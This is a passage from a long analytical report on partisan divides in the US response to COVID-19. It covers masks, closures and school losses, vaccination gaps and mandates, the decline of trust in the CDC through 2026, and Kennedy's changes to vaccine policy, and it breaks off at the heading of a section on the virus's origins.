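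The lead author, Tom Jefferson, nevertheless told an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference, and several commentators said mandates had failed. In March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called the claim that "masks don't work" a misleading interpretation and said the results were inconclusive. Her reading fits the numbers better. The trials, none of which tested an American mandate, are compatible with a modest benefit from promoting surgical masks but give little support for a large one.

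### Whether closures worked, and what they cost

The evidence on closures comes from comparing places and dates, because no government randomly assigned cities to lock down. Parker, Mejia and Pestilli (2021), in *The spread of COVID-19 increases with individual mobility*, scored movement in 3,107 US counties from 0 to 100. Each extra point was associated with daily case growth 0.15 percentage points faster two weeks later. At that rate, a 20-point fall in movement would slow daily growth by 3 percentage points. If cases had been growing by 10% a day, their doubling time would lengthen from about seven days to ten. But the relationship was positive in only two-thirds of counties, and the researchers do not claim it was causal.

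Less movement probably slowed the virus. It is harder to establish how much of the drop in movement was due to government orders, because frightened people stay at home anyway. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) compared similar businesses on either side of boundaries between places with different rules. Customer traffic fell by about 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of them. This equally weakens the claim that stay-at-home orders saved huge numbers of lives and the claim that the orders themselves wrecked the economy.

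Some restrictions seem to have reduced transmission more than others. Brauner and colleagues (2021) compared 41 countries during the first wave and estimated that limiting gatherings to ten people or fewer cut transmission by about 42%. Adding a stay-at-home order to other measures cut it by only about a further 13%. Closing schools and universities cut it by an estimated 38%, but countries usually closed both within days of each other, so the researchers could not separate their effects.

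School closures did the clearest harm. Between 2019 and 2022, the average mathematics score of American eighth-graders fell by 8 points on the main national test. Scores fell even where schools had reopened early, so closures were only part of the cause. Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues (2022) used test results from 2.1 million pupils to isolate the effect of closures. Where schools taught remotely for most of 2020–21, pupils in high-poverty schools lost the equivalent of about 22 weeks of mathematics teaching, compared with 13 weeks in low-poverty schools. Where schools stayed in person, the losses were smaller and the gap between high- and low-poverty schools did not widen.

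These costs are more relevant to the decisions of autumn 2020 than to those of March, when nobody knew how dangerous the virus was to children or how readily they spread it. By autumn, officials had months of experience from European schools that had reopened. Yet *Politics, Markets, and Pandemics* (Hartney and Finger, 2022) found that a school district's partisanship predicted whether it reopened in person far better than the severity of its local outbreak did.

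### *In Covid's Wake* and its critics

Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, argue in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that American institutions handled this uncertainty badly. They say that earlier pandemic plans had doubted the value of long closures, and that officials overstated weak evidence and sometimes told "noble lies". They also say that professionals who could work from home gave too little thought to people who could not. In their view, defenders of the restrictions treated criticism as a moral failing, which made it harder for institutions to correct their mistakes. Their main example is the reaction to the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, in which three scientists proposed protecting vulnerable people while everyone else returned to normal life.

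Critics dispute much of this. Macedo and Lee rely on a 2019 World Health Organization report about pandemic influenza, but Rogé Karma of *The Atlantic* pointed out that the report endorsed masks, some business closures and travel restrictions in certain circumstances. The report also rated most of the evidence as weak, so it partly supports both sides. Macedo and Lee also note that Democratic and Republican states had similar death rates before vaccines arrived. Thomas Bollyky, who led one of the studies they cite, replied that the measures were meant to reduce infections and had done so.

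Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist, accused them of defending the Declaration by replacing its bold claim, that society could shield the vulnerable while the virus spread, with the much more defensible claim that lockdowns did harm. Adam Gaffney, a lung specialist, objected that working-class Americans and people of colour had supported school closures more than richer white Americans had. Other critics pointed out that a Republican administration ran the federal government throughout 2020 and often played down the virus, which fits poorly with an account that focuses on progressive experts.

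Macedo and Lee make a stronger case about how officials treated dissent than about whether the measures worked. Four days after the Declaration appeared, Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, privately called its authors "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "devastating" rebuttal. The Declaration had serious practical problems, particularly for old people who lived with younger relatives, but officials could have explained them without belittling its authors. Weak evidence of a benefit does not show that the measures failed, and officials in March 2020 could not wait for trials. That excuse weakened with time, and the United States never ran a large randomized trial of community masking.

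### Refusing to cooperate and disagreeing with a policy

The partisan gaps in behaviour reflect both people who would not make an effort for others and people who had reasons to think the effort misguided. Allcott and colleagues' economic model helps separate the two. In the model, people may take fewer precautions because precautions cost them more, as they do for a waiter who cannot work from home, or because they face less risk. These differences need not be wasteful. Waste arises when similar people in similar danger behave differently because they disagree about how great the danger is, since society could get the same total amount of distancing at a lower cost. The researchers estimate this waste at about $2.7 billion a year, or roughly $8 per American, but the figure depends on several simplifying assumptions and excludes any lives lost because people did too little overall.

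A parent who wanted schools open in October 2020 but stayed at home when she was ill was cooperating despite disagreeing with a policy, whereas a man who accepted that masks protected others but refused to wear one because Democrats did was withholding cooperation. The survey with cash prizes suggests that many people fell somewhere between, having sincerely adopted their party's view of the danger. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Palace, Madan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that fear of the virus predicted whether people protected themselves. Its evidence is weak because the researchers recruited 1,262 mostly well-educated people through social media and their own contacts.

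Treating every Republican who opposed a mandate as someone who refused to cooperate exaggerates how much cooperation failed, especially over schools, where later evidence on learning supports many of those who wanted to reopen. It also gives reasonable critics less reason to listen the next time officials ask for help. But where people sincerely doubted the danger and were wrong, the virus spread just as it would have if they had not cared about infecting others.

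## How vaccination came to follow party lines

In September 2020, Republicans were almost as willing as Democrats to take a COVID-19 vaccine. By October 2021, nine in ten Democrats but only six in ten Republicans had received at least one dose. The parties diverged even though getting vaccinated took far less effort than a year of distancing and a Republican administration had paid for much of the vaccines' development. The change of president may have added to the difference, but a wide gap had already appeared while Trump was in office.

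### Willingness before and after the vaccines arrived

From July 2020, Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether they would take an FDA-approved vaccine if it were free and available immediately. Democrats were much more willing than Republicans that summer. In early September, Trump said a vaccine could be ready in October, just before the election, which raised fears of a rushed approval. Democrats' willingness dropped from 78% in late August to 53% in late September, according to Gallup figures in National Review's *Look Who’s Skeptical of a Coronavirus Vaccine Now*. Republicans' willingness rose from 37% to 49%, and Gallup suggested that Trump's promotion of the vaccine explained both changes.

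Democrats regained their confidence by the end of the year. By the autumn of 2021, people could report whether they had been vaccinated. TribLive published Gallup's figures for that period, and KFF (2021) ran its own survey.

| Survey | What people reported | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, late August 2020 | Willing to be vaccinated | 78% | 37% | 41 |
| Gallup, late September 2020 | Willing to be vaccinated | 53% | 49% | 4 |
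| Gallup, November 2020 | Willing to be vaccinated | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| Gallup, 15 December 2020 – 3 January 2021 | Willing to be vaccinated | 83% | 45% | 38 |
| Gallup, September 2021 | Had at least one dose | 92% | 56% | 36 |
| KFF, October 2021 | Had at least one dose | 90% | 61% | 29 |

False claims of vaccination were probably not widespread. Pew Research Center found in August 2021 that the share of adults who reported receiving a dose closely matched CDC records.

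The near-tie of September 2020 shows that political news could shift the gap quickly, but Republicans never overtook Democrats in these polls. YouGov's *Vaccination fears rise, especially among Democrats* (2020) reports that, among people with the same level of trust in the vaccine's safety, Democrats were still more willing to be vaccinated that month. *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy*, which tracked attitudes from March to August 2020, found that Republicans had also started out less favorable toward a future COVID-19 vaccine. On a scale from 1 to 7, Democrats averaged 5.39 at the start and held steady, while Republicans averaged 4.57 and then declined.

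Republican politicians were not campaigning against the vaccine at this stage. *Partisan Differences in Legislators’ Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* (Engel-Rebitzer, Stokes and colleagues, 2022) sorted 14,519 tweets by state and federal legislators into topics. The success of Operation Warp Speed accounted for 12.3% of the content of Republicans' vaccine tweets and 2.4% of Democrats'. Democrats wrote more about flu shots, anti-vaccine activists and who should be vaccinated first. Republican leaders were therefore presenting the vaccine favourably as an American achievement, which is different from urging supporters to take it. The word "mandate" was already more typical of Republican tweets before the FDA had authorized any vaccine.

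### Who remained unvaccinated

More Republicans got vaccinated in 2021 than had said they would, but progress then slowed. About 41% of Republicans were refusing the vaccine in the spring, according to PBS's *As more Americans get vaccinated, 41% of Republicans still refuse COVID-19 shots*. By late August 37% were, compared with 5% of Democrats, according to Marist Poll's *COVID, Sep 2021*.

In a separate analysis of its surveys, KFF (2021) found that Republicans and people who leaned Republican made up 42% of unvaccinated adults in April and 60% in October. The total number of unvaccinated people fell over those months, with unvaccinated Republicans going from about 18% of all adults to 16% and unvaccinated Democrats from about 15% to under 5%. Most of the people who got vaccinated in that period were Democrats, and party became a stronger predictor of vaccination than age, race, education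 or health insurance.

Reluctance in other groups did not last as long. In *US Public Attitudes Toward COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates*, a survey published in December 2020, 44% of Black respondents expected to get vaccinated, compared with 64% of everyone else. By October 2021, 73% of Black adults and 72% of White adults had received a dose. The survey also found a 32-point gap between the parties, which barely narrowed afterward.

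Republicans who got vaccinated often saw vaccination differently from Democrats who did. 73% of vaccinated Republicans told KFF it was a personal choice, while 81% of vaccinated Democrats called it everyone's responsibility to protect others. More than half of vaccinated Republicans also thought the news exaggerated the pandemic. Many had evidently gotten vaccinated without accepting that people shared a responsibility to protect each other.

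### Party loyalty and moral values

*Behind political affiliation* (Fortunato and Lombini, 2025) studied vaccination in 3,099 counties from January 2021 to May 2022. It classed a county as safe Democratic or safe Republican if the same party had won it in all four presidential elections from 2008 to 2020, and as a swing county otherwise. Vaccination rates in swing counties were between those of the other two groups. After adjusting for income, age, health insurance, COVID-19 deaths and other differences, the study estimated that vaccination rates rose 4.8 percentage points less in safe Republican counties than in safe Democratic ones between the first and second quarters of 2021. By the spring of 2022, they had risen 12.7 points less.

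Vaccination also differed among Republican counties. In about two-thirds of the safe Republican counties, Trump had won a larger share of the vote than earlier Republican nominees. By the spring of 2022, vaccination rates in these counties had lost 5.9 points relative to other Republican counties. A general conservative dislike of government advice does not easily explain that difference, although Trump may have gained most in places that distrusted institutions for other reasons.

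The researchers then asked whether moral values could explain the party gap. Using surveys from 2015 to 2018, they scored each county on how much its residents emphasized loyalty and respect for authority ("communal" values) relative to care and fairness ("universalist" values). Counties with stronger communal values had lower vaccination rates. When the researchers looked only at the 25% of counties with the strongest communal values, safe Republican counties lost 2.1 points in the second quarter of 2021 instead of 4.8, or 56% less. By the spring of 2022, they had lost 9.2 points instead of 12.7, only 28% less.

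Some of the apparent party loyalty may therefore be a difference in values, but values explain less of the gap over time. Fortunato and Lombini emphasize the 56% figure and say that values weakened the association with Trump support by up to 80%, although their estimates imply no more than 67%. They do not claim to have shown causation. It may also be impossible to separate the effects of values and party with county data, since people partly choose a party that shares their values and partly learn their values from it.

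### Whether the change of president explains the gap

Before COVID-19, willingness to follow federal vaccine advice already depended partly on who was president. In January 2003, when George W. Bush's administration was preparing for a possible smallpox attack, Republicans were about 10 points more willing than Democrats to take the smallpox vaccine. In October 2009, under Obama, Democrats were about 10 points more willing to take the swine flu vaccine. The gap in 2015 was only about 3 points for the measles vaccine, which administrations of both parties had long recommended.

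The differences came mainly from beliefs about the vaccines' safety rather than worry about the diseases. Distrust of government accounted for about a third of the party difference in beliefs about the swine flu vaccine's safety. Parents also acted on their doubts. In California's most Republican school districts, the share of kindergartners whose parents claimed a religious or philosophical exemption was about 3 percentage points higher under Obama than under Bush, while the share did not rise in the most Democratic districts.

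If the same thing had driven the COVID-19 gap, Democrats should have been the more reluctant party until Biden took office on 20 January 2021. Their sudden loss of confidence in September 2020 fits that prediction, but they were 41 points more willing than Republicans to get vaccinated in August, under Trump, and 38 points more willing just before he left office. Some people who answered the December survey may have been anticipating Biden's presidency, but that cannot explain the August result. The COVID-19 gap was also several times larger than the earlier ones.

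Biden's inauguration may have widened the partisan gap in vaccination. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Politics in Public Health*, compared vaccination before and after it. The share of people refusing the vaccine dropped by more than 8 percentage points in California but by about 3 in Texas. Among people over 65, the daily pace of vaccination also fell in strongly Republican counties relative to Democratic ones. By their main estimate, a county's pace fell by about 16% relative to one where Trump's margin was 20 points smaller. The shift appeared within days of the inauguration and was almost absent in counties that had switched between the parties since 2000.

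The timing is good evidence that the presidency mattered. But the study covers only one month after the inauguration, when doses were scarce and distribution was changing quickly, so it cannot show how much of the gap in October 2021 came from the change of president.

A governor's party may have mattered too. Fortunato and Lombini found vaccination rates about 3.5 points higher in safe Republican counties when the governor was a Republican, and about 3 points higher in safe Democratic counties when the governor was a Democrat. In March 2020, by contrast, Republican governors' stay-at-home advice had more influence in Democratic-leaning areas. One possible reason is that Republican governors generally recommended vaccination while defending the right to refuse it, which their own voters may have found easier to accept than advice to stay at home.

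### What the mandates of 2021 did

In September 2021, Biden announced that federal employees and contractors would have to be vaccinated. Companies with at least 100 employees would have to require either vaccination or weekly testing. The administration also ordered vaccination for staff at health facilities that received federal money, and several states had already imposed similar rules. Johnson and Fingerhut (2021) reported in *Poll* that Democrats overwhelmingly supported the workplace plan while most Republicans opposed it. In January 2022, the Supreme Court allowed the rule for health workers but blocked the one for large employers, the broadest of the requirements, before it took full effect.

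Many employers set their own vaccine requirements. In October 2021, a quarter of workers told KFF that their employer required vaccination, up from 9% in June. Among unvaccinated workers, 72% said they would quit if their employer required vaccination and offered no testing option. Only 5% of unvaccinated adults said they had left a job over a requirement, although many had not yet faced one.

Mandates for health workers modestly increased vaccination. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* reports that state requirements raised the vaccinated share by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points, mostly in the first four weeks. Since 84% to 88% of these workers were already vaccinated, even a small increase reached a sizeable share of the rest. Stricter rules seem to have worked better. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* summarizes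 research on nursing-home staff in which vaccination rose by 5.4 points where staff had no testing option and by 2.2 points where they could test instead.

These findings are weak evidence of what a mandate would do to a largely unwilling population. Health workers have medical training and a strong professional reason to accept vaccines, and the Delta wave was frightening people into getting vaccinated at the same time. Also, the share of adults nationally who said they had received a dose was 72% in both September and October.

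### Whether mandates caused a backlash

Critics of mandates feared that people who felt coerced would refuse other vaccines later. In 2024, Rains and Richards reported such an effect, with lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines in states that had imposed COVID-19 vaccine mandates than in states that had banned them.

*US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reanalyzed Rains and Richards's data and traced their result to their choice to compare states with similar COVID-19 vaccination rates. Suppose two states each reach 70%, one through a mandate and the other entirely through volunteers. The mandate state's vaccinated population will include more reluctant people, who are less likely to want a booster, even if the mandate made nobody more hostile to vaccines. Without that restriction, the mandate states had higher uptake of boosters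 and of flu vaccines for adults and children. Fitzgerald does not conclude that mandates caused the higher uptake, because the two groups of states differed in many other ways.

More direct evidence for a backlash comes from state bans on requiring proof of vaccination. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (Brosi, Tung and colleagues, 2026) compared counties within 150 miles of the borders of states that passed such bans. In states where the governor imposed the ban by executive order, weekly first doses among people under 65 rose by about 40% relative to counties across the border. The increase lasted eight weeks and was concentrated in counties with more Trump voters and more vaccine hesitancy. The researchers suggest that people became more willing to get vaccinated once they no longer felt they might be forced to.

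That is plausible, but the researchers found no effect across all the bans together or in states where the legislature passed them. There is no obvious reason a governor's order would reassure people when a law did not. Some of the orders came in the spring of 2021, as states were opening vaccination to all adults, so if neighboring states did this at slightly different times, the difference could look like an effect of the ban. The evidence that mandates raised vaccination among the workers they covered is better than the evidence that they reduced it elsewhere. How mandates affected Republicans' feelings about vaccines in general is much less certain.

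### Boosters, influenza and childhood vaccines

The gap reappeared among people who were already vaccinated. In October 2021, 55% of fully vaccinated Democrats and 26% of fully vaccinated Republicans told KFF they would definitely get a recommended booster. Another 38% of the vaccinated Republicans said they probably or definitely would not. By September 2023, a third of all adults definitely did not want that autumn's updated vaccine, and Republicans were still much less likely to plan on getting it, according to BenefitsPRO's *Partisan divide extends to COVID-19 vaccination intentions* (2023). Republicans who had two doses were not opposed to every vaccine, so the booster gap probably reflects different judgements of the remaining danger as well as distrust.

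Opinion of vaccines in general also differed by party before COVID-19 vaccines were available. On the seven-point scale in *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy*, Democrats averaged 5.83 and Republicans 5.17 in March 2020. Both averages had fallen by August, and the Republican average fell faster. Democratic legislators were already promoting influenza vaccination more that year, giving it 5.9% of the content of their vaccine tweets, compared with 2.6% for Republicans. The dispute over COVID-19 may have deepened this existing difference over other vaccines.

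Childhood vaccination has declined nationally since the pandemic. The share of kindergartners exempt from at least one required vaccine rose from 2.5% in the 2019–20 school year to 3.6% in 2024–25, according to the CDC. Coverage with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from about 95% to 92.5%. The CDC does not record parents' party, and missed appointments and looser exemption rules could also have contributed, so these figures cannot show how much of the decline is partisan.

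Trump's return to office in January 2025 is a poor test of whether people trust vaccine advice more under their own party's president, because his administration also began changing the advice, under a health secretary who had long criticized vaccines. A Democrat who now ignores a federal recommendation may distrust the president, or may be following the advice the same agency gave two years earlier.

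## Trust in public-health agencies

Early in the pandemic, large majorities in both parties trusted the CDC. Republicans' opinion of it had fallen sharply by 2021, and Democrats' opinion fell sharply after control of the agency changed in 2025. Some Democrats now doubt federal vaccine advice, as many Republicans have since 2020.

### Trust by party since 2019

Gallup has periodically asked Americans to rate the CDC's performance since 2003. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that 64% rated it excellent or good in 2019 and 40% in 2021. The rating stayed near 40% until 2024, then dropped to 31% in 2025 and 26% in September 2026. The first drop came mainly from Republicans and the second mainly from Democrats. The FDA's rating was 25%, also the lowest Gallup had recorded for it.

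Other pollsters ask about trust rather than performance. In 2020, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans told KFF that they trusted the CDC for information about the coronavirus. KFF's later question is about vaccines, so the answers are not strictly comparable. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, measures trust in the CDC's health recommendations in general, and HealthDay's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026) gives the results by party.

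| Question about the CDC | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: performance is excellent or good | 2019 | – | 70% |
| | 2021 | – | 16% |
| | 2024 | 65% | 19% |
| | September 2026 | 20% | 32% |
| KFF: trust it for vaccine information | September 2023 | 88% | 40% |
| | April 2025 | about 70% | 51% |
| | January 2026 | 55% | 43% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont: trust its health recommendations | Spring 2025 | 92% | 63% |
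| | Spring 2026 | 34% | 67% |

Democrats' trust fell by 33 to 58 points between the first and last figures in each series. Republicans' trust rose by 3 to 13 points over the same periods, far too little to offset that loss. Gallup asked its CDC question of only about 600 people in 2026, and each party's figure could be off by five points or more, but that is too little to explain a swing of this size.

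The Gallup and Harvard polls found different levels of trust because they asked different questions. A Republican who thinks the CDC did a mediocre job may still believe what it publishes about food poisoning. In the Harvard polls, overall trust stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025, according to PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*. By that measure, the pandemic did less lasting damage than Gallup's ratings suggest, and the steepest loss of trust came afterwards.

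Trust in the FDA changed in a similar way. WYDaily (2025) reports that between September 2023 and April 2025, trust in the agency's vaccine information fell from 86% to 67% among Democrats and rose from 42% to 52% among Republicans. Scientists as a group lost less trust. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 66% in October 2024, while Democrats' confidence hardly changed.

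### How the agencies lost Republicans' trust

Reversals in mask advice gave people one reason to doubt the agencies. The CDC recommended masks again in July 2021 because of the Delta variant, but the April 2020 reversal was harder to defend because officials had earlier mixed the question of whether masks worked with the need to save them for hospitals.

Officials also made claims with more certainty than their data supported. In August 2020 the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, claimed that plasma from recovered patients would save 35 of every 100 people treated. He had confused a relative reduction with an absolute one, and soon apologized. A drop from 10 deaths per 100 patients to 6.5 is a 35% relative reduction, but it saves only three or four of every 100 patients. In March 2021 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said that data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus",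 and the agency qualified her remark within days.

Experiments by Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) suggest that overconfident reassurance harms trust. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, they showed different descriptions of a vaccine to more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Vague, reassuring descriptions lowered trust in health authorities and didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated. Frank descriptions of a vaccine's drawbacks raised trust but made people less willing to take it. Officials who wanted high uptake quickly therefore had an incentive to be less than candid, which fits Macedo and Lee's charge of "noble lies".

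Both administrations put political pressure on the CDC. In August 2020 the CDC stopped recommending tests for some people who had been exposed but had no symptoms. It reversed the change in September, after *The New York Times* reported that the health department had posted the new advice over scientists' objections. That month *Politico* revealed that Trump's appointees had been demanding changes to the CDC's weekly scientific reports. Under Biden, the CDC consulted a teachers' union on its February 2021 guidance for reopening schools and adopted some of the union's wording. Many Democrats also reacted to the pressure in 2020, briefly losing confidence in a future vaccine.

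Trump also publicly attacked the agencies while he was in charge of them. In July 2020 he shared a message claiming that the CDC and most doctors were lying about the virus. In September he said that CDC director Robert Redfield had been confused when he testified about masks and vaccines. In a KFF poll that month, about 60% of Republicans trusted the CDC for coronavirus information, down roughly 30 points since the spring, while Democrats' trust had fallen by much less. Republicans therefore lost much of their trust in the CDC under Trump, before Biden's appointees took over.

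SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,208 adults in February 2022 for *Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19*. Respondents with lower trust mainly complained that recommendations were politically influenced and inconsistent. Those with a great deal of trust more often cited clear, science-based advice, and seldom cited how well the agencies had controlled the virus. However, people who distrust an agency because their party does may give the same reasons as people who noticed its mistakes.

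Mistakes alone cannot explain the party gap, because Democrats lived through the same reversals and 88% of them still trusted the CDC on vaccines in 2023. The parties differed in how their leaders and media portrayed the mistakes, and in how much their supporters disliked the restrictions that the advice was used to justify. The mistakes probably did most of their damage by giving hostile politicians real failures to cite.

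### Kennedy's changes to vaccine policy

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. His main target was the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the panel of outside experts that had advised on who should get the first COVID-19 doses. For 60 years it had reviewed evidence in public and voted on recommendations. The CDC's director almost always adopted them, and insurers then paid for the recommended vaccines. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members in June 2025, as TechTarget's *47% of patients trust CDC, down from start of RFK Jr. tenure* reports, and their replacements included several opponents of vaccines.

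On 5 December the new panel voted to drop the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine on the day of birth. A month later the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11. It now recommended vaccines for flu, rotavirus and hepatitis A, among others, only for children at high risk or after a talk with a doctor (KIOS, *Health officials slash the number of vaccines recommended for all kids*, 2026). Insurance would still cover them. Officials confirmed that they had made the change without formal public comment or the panel's input.

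Kennedy said that the shorter schedule "rebuilds trust in public health", and officials cited falling vaccination rates as evidence that parents had lost confidence. The first polls showed little sign that trust was recovering. In the weeks after the announcement, KFF (2026) found that only 44% of adults had confidence in federal health agencies to make recommendations about childhood vaccines. Since September, trust in the CDC had fallen by 9 points among Democrats and stayed about the same among Republicans.

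The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 a federal judge stopped the new panel from meeting and suspended the cut to the vaccine schedule, holding that Kennedy had probably violated federal procedures. Trump tried again in August with an order that gave officials 90 days to make plans, including for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots. According to KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), the order was unlikely to have a sweeping effect. Mint's *Trump Officials to Miss His Vaccine Recommendation Deadline* reported that the health department had sent the White House a draft but was expected to miss the 8 November deadline.

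The court case over Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments was still going on in November. At a hearing on 6 October, the administration asked appeals court judges to lift the block on his appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). One judge could not tell what authority the original order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. Jaxen reports in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a commentary critical of the court's intervention, that the CDC had also begun seeking nominations for new members and that the panel's next meeting was set for February 2027.

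The ruling protected the old schedule but left the government with no working way to update it. The Associated Press's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* gives the example of mFlusiva, the first flu vaccine made with mRNA technology. The FDA approved it for people aged 50 to 64, but the CDC, citing "legal uncertainties and inquiries", kept the previous year's list of flu vaccines, which does not include mFlusiva.

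### States and doctors' groups issue their own advice

In September 2025 California, Oregon and Washington, soon joined by Hawaii, formed the West Coast Health Alliance to publish joint vaccine recommendations. Several north-eastern states, including New York and Massachusetts, announced a similar partnership that month. Fifteen Democratic governors also belong to a broader group, the Governors Public Health Alliance, which has criticized federal plans to change the categories of vaccine recommendations. Florida's surgeon general, by contrast, said on the day the western states announced their alliance that he would seek to end all the state's vaccine requirements, including those for schoolchildren.

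Medical societies took over part of the federal committee's work. They now review evidence and issue recommendations with a University of Minnesota researcher, and the trade association for private health insurers has decided to follow their recommendations. The societies recommend mFlusiva as an option. They have also lengthened the recommended season for offering pregnant women a vaccine against RSV, a virus that can be dangerous to newborns, because outbreaks sometimes last longer than the season in the official guidance.

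These substitutes keep vaccines available to many people, but they have drawbacks. The societies debate in private, whereas the old federal committee met in public. In some states, pharmacists are not allowed to give a vaccine that the federal committee has not recommended, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which summarizes reporting by *The Guardian*. State alliances led by one party are also in a poor position to persuade the other party's supporters. KFF (2026) found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust their state's officials for health information. Trust in state health departments also fell, from 80% to 66% in a year, though Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* shows that it was still well above trust in the CDC, at 50%.

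### Whether trust follows the party in power

Democrats may have lost trust in the CDC because it answered to Trump or because of what it did under Kennedy. KFF's April 2025 poll fits the first explanation better. Kennedy had not yet dismissed the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, but Democrats' trust was already about 18 points lower than in 2023 and Republicans' was 11 points higher, based on figures in the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. The poll can't fully separate the two explanations, because Kennedy's views were already well known and the health department had just begun mass layoffs.

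The Harvard poll supports the second explanation. That spring 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC's recommendations, and their trust collapsed over the following year, as the policies changed. In the 2026 poll, 68% of the public thought that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on recommendations, and 60% said that too many decisions bypassed standard processes. Distrustful Americans made similar complaints in 2022, although many of the people making them now are Democrats.

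Republicans' trust in the CDC fell back from 51% in April 2025 to 43% by January 2026 in KFF's polling, even though their own president controlled the agency. KFF also found that fewer than half of either party had confidence in the agencies to base decisions on science. Yet 80% of Republicans approved of what the federal health agencies had been doing, compared with 14% of Democrats. Brian Castrucci, head of the de Beaumont Foundation, told PBS that Republican support might drop further under another Democratic president. Both control of the agency and its conduct evidently affect trust, and distrust has persisted after control changed.

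An agency can serve as a common reference for both parties only if both trust it at the same time. In Gallup's polling, Republicans were the less approving party in 2024, at 19%, and Democrats were in 2026, at 20%. New leadership changed which party approved less but barely raised the lower approval rate.

Without a source that both parties trust, even basic facts become partisan disputes. In August 2026, Pennsylvania reported two deaths associated with measles, which the CDC posted and then deleted. Kennedy had suggested that the deaths might be fabricated, and a political fight with the state's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, followed, according to Mint. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP interview with CDC Director Erica Schwartz* reports that Schwartz, the director since August, said Kennedy had no part in the deletion. Associated Press' *CDC director draws doubts from employees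 and ire from legislators* reports that by late November House Democrats were investigating her and a Democratic senator had called on her to resign. About 30% of the agency's staff had left, and the country was in its worst measles epidemic in more than three decades.

People can also doubt good advice because they distrust its source. Some recent research suggests that one dose of the HPV vaccine, which prevents certain cancers, may protect as well as two, at least for girls. The old committee began studying the question in 2024. Kennedy ordered the change to one dose on his own in January 2026, and the judge suspended it. Medical societies may eventually reach the same conclusion, but Jason Schwartz, a health-policy researcher at Yale, expects mainstream experts to distrust even the administration's sound recommendations.

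The party gap in trust extends beyond health agencies. KSL's *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* describes a survey that found a much wider party gap in trust in federal information than during Trump's first term, a shift that first appeared under Biden. The parties still agree on more than their views of the CDC would suggest. In the Harvard poll, 91% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported requiring vaccines for school.

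### Why people still trust their own doctors

Americans trust their own doctors far more than the CDC, which suggests that the CDC's loss of trust does not reflect a general rejection of medical expertise. In July 2026, 86% of adults trusted their doctor for health information, compared with 51% for the CDC and 34% for Kennedy, according to KFF figures in Talking Points Memo's *The HHS Appears to Be Prepping for Big Changes*. Among Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement, 86% trusted their own provider and 74% trusted Kennedy. KFF also found that parents who support Kennedy's health movement were more likely to trust their child's pediatrician than to trust him.

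Doctors as a profession did much worse. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) draws on surveys of more than 440,000 people in all 50 states. The share with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, with large declines in every demographic group. "A lot" is a higher bar than KFF's "fair amount", so the two results cannot be compared directly. Still, they suggest that trust survived in particular doctors rather than in medicine as an institution. Patients can often choose their own doctor, who isn't replaced after an election, and judge her by how she has treated them.

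Personal doctors are therefore a partial exception to the effect of party control, but they cannot do all of an agency's work. A pediatrician who advises families still relies on others to track outbreaks and weigh safety data from millions of doses. Many pediatricians used to send parents to the CDC for that information. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, found that many now feel unable to, and that some have started writing their own information for parents.

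## The dispute over where the virus came from

Scientists have two main explanations for how the virus began infecting people. It may have spread from animals, probably through the wildlife trade that supplied markets in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors found the first known cases. Or it may have spread through a research accident, for example if a scientist caught it while sampling bats or working in a laboratory. Such an accident could have involved a natural virus rather than an engineered one. In the United States, the accident theory became associated with Republicans, and for about a year many Democrats, journalists and scientists dismissed it as a conspiracy theory. The question remains open, largely because China has not released the records that could settle it.

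### The evidence for the market

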